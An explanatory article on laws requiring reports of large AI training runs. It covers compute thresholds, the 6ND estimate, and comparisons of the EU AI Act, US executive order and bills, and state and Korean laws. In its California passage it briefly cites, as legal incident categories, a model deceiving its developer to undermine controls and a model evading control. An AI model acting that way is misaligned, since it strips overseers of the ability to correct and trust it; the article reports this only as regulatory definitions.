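# Reporting thresholds and lists of known risk patterns for large AI training runs

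## What a reporting duty consists of and how a training run is measured

A reporting duty for AI training requires a developer to tell a public authority about a very large training run, or about the model that comes out of it. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 computing operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 to define the models they cover. Reporting duties are much older than AI. Banks report large cash payments, doctors report certain infections, and tax advisers report some of the schemes they sell. The argument for reporting AI training usually starts from the fact that a developer knows months ahead what it intends to train, while a government may learn of the model only when it goes on sale.

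### The parts of a reporting regime

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists four things that a reporting system has to specify: the events that people must report, the information they must give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The list was meant for accidents and other harm from AI already in use, but it also applies to training runs, with two additions: the deadline for reporting and the recipient's powers.

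| Part | What the law has to settle | Possible answers for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Who owes the report | The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips |
| Trigger | Which fact creates the duty | An amount of computation, a match with a list, a general description of danger |
| Timing | When the report falls due | Before the run starts, soon after it passes a threshold, before release |
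| Recipient | Who gets the report | A regulator or a security agency |
| Content | What the report contains | The size of the run, the protection of the model against theft, test results |
| Powers | What the recipient may do next | File it, share it with other agencies, ask questions, inspect, order changes |

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, worked through nearly the same questions when it drafted model rules for the disclosure of tax schemes. According to FM Magazine's *OECD releases draft mandatory disclosure rules*, it also considered what should happen to people who fail to report. Non-reporting is a serious worry for AI as well, because developers normally decide for themselves whether the trigger applies to them. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a duty may achieve little if each company alone judges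 whether it is covered. Reviewing reports also costs money. The same study cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

A developer with a duty to report can proceed without anyone's consent once it has filed the report, whereas one that needs a licence cannot lawfully proceed until an authority approves. A single law can contain both requirements. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, describes a 2024 US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have required developers of smaller models to register in advance and run benchmark tests, and developers of larger ones to get a permit before training or deployment.

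Bommasani and colleagues think that companies can give commercially sensitive information to a government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. A duty to publish carries more risk, but it also lets journalists, researchers and civil society act on the information. In the United States, such a duty may also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts more readily uphold a mandate to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The size of a training run probably fits that description better than a company's opinion of how dangerous its model is.

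### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger for a reporting duty is a number. The law names a quantity and a value, and anyone above that value must report. For example, a traveller who brings more than $10,000 in cash into the United States has to declare it, and can find out whether the duty applies by counting the money. When the quantity is training computation, the trigger is called a compute threshold. With a numerical trigger, people can know in advance whether they have to report, and an inspector who checks should reach the same answer.

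A catalogue is an official list of known patterns, and anything that matches an entry must be reported. Public-health law, for example, requires doctors to notify the authorities of measles or cholera. Size is irrelevant, since one case of cholera is enough. Catalogues are therefore good at picking out dangers that experts already understand and that a count would miss. In tax law, an entry may describe a feature of an arrangement, called a hallmark, without naming a specific scheme. FM Magazine gives the example of a promoter who requires the client to keep the tax plan confidential.

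A catch-all clause covers what the number and the list leave out. Many public-health laws add to their list of diseases any other infection that, in the doctor's judgement, could seriously harm the public. Doctors must therefore report such an infection even if it is new and officials have not yet named it. Bommasani and colleagues see the same advantage in defining reportable AI accidents by the harm done, because regulators can then learn of dangers that nobody had thought to list. They also warn that over-broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones, and advise starting with a narrow definition.

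### Rules, standards and the errors they make

Lawyers treat the choice between a precise trigger and an open one as a choice between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a rule as a fixed legal result that follows from one or more "triggering facts". Under a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, for example, the car's speed alone determines whether the driver broke the law. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compares a police officer who may fine only those driving above 55 with an officer told only to "ensure safe driving". The second instruction is a standard, and whoever applies it must decide what is safe for the particular road and weather.

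*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they are given content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an official or a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it. Whether the law is simple or complicated is a separate question. A catalogue of two hundred precisely worded entries is therefore a rule, although it is complicated and can look like a compromise between the other two triggers, because its drafters settled every entry in advance. Its catch-all clause is a standard, because what it covers is decided only when it is applied.

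Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare specific rules with broad principles for regulating the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce. Because experts still understand the risks poorly, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, under close supervision, and move towards rules later. This advice mainly concerns how developers should behave. It applies less easily to deciding who the law covers, because a company that cannot tell whether it must report will either report everything or wait to be asked. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore prefer an easily measured quantity for deciding which models a law covers.

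A precise rule will miss some cases that matter (under-inclusion) and catch some that do not (over-inclusion). Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. The rule keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A threshold based on training computation produces the same errors, because a very large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers took MegaSyn, a tool for designing medicines, and made it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Specialised models like this can need very little computation, so a threshold low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary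 models.

A regulator needs more authority to extend a rule to a case it misses than to excuse a case it wrongly covers. Schauer imagines a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". An official who lets in a well-behaved guide dog seems only to hold back, while one who uses the rule to keep out bears and pigs seems to claim a power that nobody granted. Schauer concedes that this impression depends on which kind of official mistake one fears more. Still, the difference explains why open clauses matter so much to a reporting regime. A regulator can often choose not to pursue a harmless model above the threshold, but it can reach a dangerous one below the threshold only if the legislature has already written down that power.

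### The stages of a training run

Before the main run, developers choose the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), collect and clean data, and usually test smaller versions. Then, in pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other material that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token. The training software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error.

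Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge, and the later stages make it more useful. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, people or programs score the model's answers, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model is in service, each answer requires further calculation, called inference, which is not part of training.

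Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much computation as pre-training. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so a training run's total now depends a good deal on which stages a law counts.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measure the total computation in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, and the chip's FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which at that speed would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching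 10^25 FLOP in the same week would take about 53,000 A100s.

For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The software then works backwards from the error to calculate how it depends on the signals inside the model and on the parameters themselves. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which adds 4. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as that used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For a sparse model, which uses only some of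 its parameters on any one token, N counts only those in use.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The run would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations but not the American threshold of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

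The length of a training run depends on the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips and each delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This is less than the chips' rated maximum because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. Twice as many chips would roughly halve the time without changing the total number of operations. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their delivered speed and the length of the run can estimate that total without knowing anything about the model's design.

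### Why regulators chose computation

The formula needs only two quantities, and a developer normally settles both before training begins. Few other measures are available that early. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model until it exists, or see its effect on the public until it is released. A government that wants to be told about a run before it starts, or wants the developer to protect the model from theft during training, needs a trigger that the developer can calculate in advance.

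Computation is also expensive, so a threshold based on it leaves out small organisations without a special exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. They assume a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic, and leave out staff costs. The 104-day run above takes 25 million chip-hours, or $45 million at that price. Their cost per FLOP would put it at only $25 million, because it implies that each chip does more work per hour. Few universities or start-ups could pay either amount. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so their records can be used to check a developer's figure without examining the model.

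Compute thresholds assume that computation is related to danger. This assumption rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm when they are misused or fail. But capabilities can improve unevenly as errors shrink. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could barely add or multiply until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call computation "a very crude proxy for risk", because the relationships between computation, prediction errors, capability and harm are all imperfect.

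They would therefore use the number of training operations as a first filter to bring a model to the regulator's attention, and base the choice of safety measures on closer examination. Bommasani and colleagues, who are more sceptical, accept it in that role but not as the only test. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter obligations. On that view, an operation count is easier to defend as grounds for requiring a report than for refusing a licence, because reporting a harmless model takes some staff time, while refusing a licence prevents the developer from training it.

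## What AI laws require to be reported, and when

The European Union, South Korea and three American states now have laws that refer to an amount of training computation. Most of these laws use the amount only to decide which companies or models they cover. Developers must then produce documents about a finished model, its use inside the company, or an accident. Far fewer laws require developers to tell a government that a large run is planned or under way, although early notice was one of the main reasons for measuring computation.

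The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical company that earns $2 billion a year and already sells a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 10 January, it decides to train a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training runs from 1 March to 31 July, staff start using the model internally in August, and customers get it in November.

### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal

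Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security. The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers, prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by changing the number format. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

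Companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" in training such models, which included runs that had not yet started. They also had to report how they protected the run from intruders, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This rule covered machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so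 a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. A cluster report can reach the government before any training run starts and can come from a cloud company as well as a developer, but it does not include what the machines are for.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which manages export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent rule. It would cover any training run above 10^26 operations, whether or not the resulting model fitted the order's description of a dangerous one. The Bureau kept the computing threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would file a notice every quarter if they had carried out such a run, acquired such a cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. The Bureau would then send detailed questions about training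 plans, security, weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

Under this schedule, the invented company would have filed by 15 April, six weeks into its run. If it had settled its plans in December, the notice would have been due on 15 January, before the run began. With quarterly filing, a company that decided on a run in early April could have finished it by the end of June without having to report it until 15 July. Wilfully failing to report would have been a crime under the Defense Production Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

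President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, the order inspired the high computation thresholds in later American bills.

### The European Union's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market. A provider must notify the European Commission when its model meets the main condition for being classed as a model with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties. It must do so without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

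The condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to prove them directly. A provider whose model matched the most advanced ones with less compute would also have to give notice, but it would be much harder to determine when the two-week period began.

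The two weeks can start before training begins, as soon as the provider knows that a run will cross the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, this is because developers plan their computing resources in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. The invented company knows on 10 January that its run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission by 24 January, five weeks before the run starts. Even if it noticed only on crossing the threshold, about eight days into the run, it would have to notify the Commission by late March.

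The notice only has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in most cases will be an estimate of the number of operations used in training. Article 52 does not require the provider to describe the data centre, the purpose of the run or its security. The provider may also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notice from the provider.

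Providers of models in this class must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must keep technical documentation, including records of the computation and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company, the maximum fine would be about $60 million.

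One weakness of the Act is that it exempts research and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Read alone, that exemption would cancel the early notice requirement, but the preamble's remark about advance planning is a good reason to read the Act otherwise. Still, a company that trained a model purely for its own use outside Europe, with no plan to offer it there, could reasonably argue that it had no obligation to the Commission.

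### California: documents about models, use and accidents

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which defines these as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and has used "or intends to use" that much computation. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

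The words about intention matter. The invented company's run passes 10^26 operations only in mid-May, but a newcomer with the same plan would be a frontier developer from 1 March. The legislature therefore had unfinished runs in view when it wrote the definition. It did not go on to require notice of them. Instead the law requires four kinds of document:

- Large developers publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year.
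- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others.
- Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

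This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

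The transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement. The report does not have to include the amount of training computation, even though that number can bring a company under the law. An official who doubted that a competitor had stayed below 10^26 therefore could not check by comparing published figures.

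For the invented company, the earliest routine document about the new model would be an internal-use summary some time after August. If staff did not use the model before release, or the company did not assess that use, California would first read about the model in November. The state could hear earlier only if something went wrong. Most of the law's critical safety incidents require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception, which could occur during training, is a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they warn the state attorney general of a specific and substantial danger, and it does not limit these warnings to finished models.

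The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A start-up with ample investment and no sales must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but does not face this civil penalty. Based on Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, investors' money alone could pay for a training run above the threshold, so such a company is quite possible.

SB 53 does not require advance notice of training runs, which fits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the means to check their claims. Documents about tested models serve that purpose better than a notice filed before a run's results are known.

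### New York and Illinois: registering the company

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced its text. The amendment brought key definitions closer to those in California's law and gave rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

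The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires largely the same documents. Developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, again only for large developers.

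New York also requires a disclosure statement. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a copy of the provision in the state's code, the statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. These are the kind of details found in a company register and give no advance notice of training, although the word "develop" might suggest otherwise. The developer renews the statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the reported information changes materially.

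The statement is also not a licence. The Act sets no test for the office to apply before a developer can proceed, so a complete filing and the payment appear to be enough. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

A company without a frontier model would have to file before starting its first run in New York. The state would learn that the company was entering the field, but not how large the run was or when it would end. The invented company already sells a model and would be on the register. Its new run does not change the names, owners or contacts in its filing, so New York would not learn of the run from that filing.

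New York's office might be able to fill this gap without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate clause lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would further safety and transparency. The examples in that clause concern incidents, safety plans and frameworks, but the list is explicitly open-ended. The office could arguably require notice of planned runs, although a developer could object that the state legislature never contemplated such a rule, since it spelled out what the statement must contain.

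The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026, with the same threshold, revenue line and penalties as New York's law. Its distinguishing feature, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is a yearly audit by an independent firm. Large developers must publish a summary of the audit and send the audit to the state with any redactions. Developers report incidents within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the administering authority.

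From January 2027, the law requires a large developer to have a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois, and to renew the statement every year. The duties to publish a framework and commission audits begin in January 2028. The statement has the same contents as New York's and is equally uninformative about any particular run. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its framework could come across an unfinished run, but the audit concerns compliance, and the state receives the redacted report only after the work is over.

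Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the specified computing power. Unlike California and New York, it does not mention computing power the person intends to use. Since a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a new developer halfway to that threshold could argue that it had not yet begun to train one. But a court would probably prefer a reading that gives the words "initiates the training of" some effect. The argument would matter little for notice of a training run, because Illinois does not require any.

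### South Korea's safety reports

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose total training computation reaches a threshold that a presidential decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. Under the decree, systems must also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people's safety and rights. These conditions make the Korean trigger narrower than California's, which covers any broadly capable model above its compute threshold.

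The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The risk assessment may well discuss training, but Article 32 refers to computation already used and requires the results of safety work. The invented company would therefore not have to tell the ministry in January that training was about to begin, or report at any fixed point during the run.

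Enforcement is mild. If an operator neglects these duties, the minister can investigate and order it to correct the failure. An operator that ignores the order can face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines under the Act.

### The bills before Congress

No US federal statute requires large training runs to be reported. The arrangements that replaced Biden's order are voluntary and concern models close to release. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order under which participating companies can give the government access to models before deployment. It also lists testing agreements between the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

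In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed mandatory duties in a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions closely followed the three state laws but added a minimum revenue for a company to count as a frontier developer. Developers would publish safety reports before deploying new models and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Auditors licensed by the Center would examine them, and violations would cost $1 million each.

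*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an online forum, points out that under the revenue test, a laboratory with a great deal of capital and no sales could have trained frontier models without having any obligations. It calls this the "Ilya loophole".

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its basic trigger at more than 10^26 operations, with no minimum revenue. Two higher tiers depend on money over the previous 36 months:

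- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

A developer has to meet both conditions to enter a tier. If the invented company had spent $4 billion on AI over three years, it would be in the lower tier, despite taking in about $6 billion over the same period. The commerce official in charge could raise the computation and money thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them.

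The proposed duties resemble those in state laws. Under the bill described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, all frontier developers would publish a transparency report at deployment and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers would also register, publish a framework, undergo yearly audits and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, far above the states' maximum.

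Nothing in this list gives advance notice of a run, but the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report more events during one. In California the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident, and so must be reported, only if it leads to death or injury. The bill drops that condition, so if thieves copied the invented company's unfinished model in June, after it had passed 10^26 operations, the company would have to report the theft to the Commerce Department even if no one had been hurt.

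The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary can hardly use this power on a training run the government does not know about. The bill partly addresses this for very large developers, which would have to retain an independent verification organisation with access to their records at any time. That organisation would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would be in this tier. For smaller developers, the Secretary would depend on the developer's own reports, an audit, a whistleblower or chance to learn of such a risk.

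The bill, H.R. 9925, was still pending before House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it became law, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

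### Who would learn of a run before it ends

Among the laws now in force, only the EU AI Act would routinely give a government notice of the invented company's run before it ended. New York and Illinois would know that the company trains frontier models, which they could also learn from public reporting. An American developer that plans to sell in Europe must therefore tell the European Commission about a run that no US authority has a general right to be told about. The 2023 order would have given the US government the same information, and the Commerce proposal would have added follow-up questions about security and testing.

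| Law or proposal | Operations | What triggers a report | Main content | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status | Notice before a run ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Planned or current development; possession of a large cluster | Training plans, security, weights, test results | Commerce Department | $10,000 fine and one year in prison | Revoked January 2025 | Yes, even when only planned |
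| Commerce proposal, 2024 | 10^26 | Run or cluster in the quarter or planned within six months | Short notice, then answers to questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | Same as above | Never final | Usually, but quick runs could end first |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption) | Meeting the condition, or knowing that the model will meet it | Proof that the model meets the condition | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes |
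| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Deployment, internal-use assessments, incidents | Model details, risk summaries, incident facts | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, plus registration before development | As in California, plus owners and contacts | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | Effective January 2027 | No, only notice of the company |
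| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus yearly audits | As in New York, plus audit reports | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general | As in New York | Effective January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | No, only notice of the company |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | Operating a covered system | Results of risk management | Minister of Science and ICT | 30 million won for defying an order | In force; grace period for fines | No |
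| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Deployment, incidents, registration, audits | Model details, risks, incident facts | The public; Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day | Pending in House committees, September 2026 | No, unless an incident or verifier reveals it |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier models, with a minimum revenue for developers | Deployment, incidents, audits | Safety reports, accident reports | The public; Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $1 million per violation | Discussion draft; part became the FRONTIER Act | No general notice among the reported duties |

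## Which computation counts towards the threshold

A developer can compare a training run with a threshold only after deciding which operations to count. Suppose the developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 for generating synthetic data (training examples that an AI model writes) and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If either the synthetic data or the reinforcement learning does not count, the total drops to 9 × 10^24, and the presumption that the model poses systemic risk no longer applies.

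The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and two documents help to explain the word. The first is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The second document is *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It gives the views of outside experts, which the Commission has not adopted.

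### What goes into the total

The Act's preamble counts computation used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a single model's life begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider, or someone working for it, later does to the model, even after it goes on sale.

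A provider that finishes pre-training below 10^25 therefore has to keep counting computation. If it then plans a round of reinforcement learning that will take the total over the threshold, the two-week notification period starts when it knows this, which may be months after the main run ended.

Erben and colleagues propose a more exact test, with two questions about each piece of computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
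2. Does it create training material that depends on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. The second question matters because producing the material can take far more computation than learning from it. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Likewise, when a language model writes answers during reinforcement learning, that computation counts even though it is inference, because the answers come from the model being trained.

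It is harder to decide whether to count the computation spent on generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other developers could reuse the data. It is difficult to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them. Counting this computation would also give a developer that made its own data a higher total than one that bought the same data from a supplier. A developer may also discard much of what it generates, in which case the computation has little to do with the data the model is trained on.

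However, Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model. Courts use a preamble to help interpret an EU law, but an expert recommendation has no such standing. The developer in the example should therefore count the 2 × 10^24 operations and notify the Commission.

Failed experiments are the other large use of computation in developing many models. Erben and colleagues exclude them because they add to general knowledge about training but do not contribute to the final model's parameters. The Commission's definition of a model's life also supports excluding small test runs, because they normally take place before the large pre-training run.

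Under California's SB 53, the total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention synthetic data, but its list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete, so the computation used to generate such data may or may not count. California's threshold is ten times higher, but the same question would arise for a model ten times the size of the example.

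| Computation | Amount in the example | EU AI Act and Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | Counts, according to the preamble | Excluded if reusable | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | None | Small early runs precede the model's life | Excluded | Not mentioned |
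| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 |

### Estimating the total

The Commission's guidelines provide for two methods. An architecture-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data, as in the 6ND formula. A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

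Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. Suppose the developer in the example used 4,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for 80 days (6.9 million seconds), at an average utilisation of 40%:

4,000 × 10^15 × (6.9 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At 35% utilisation, the same chips would have performed about 9.7 × 10^24 operations in that time, and the model would be below the threshold. A developer that estimates its total before training has to predict its utilisation.

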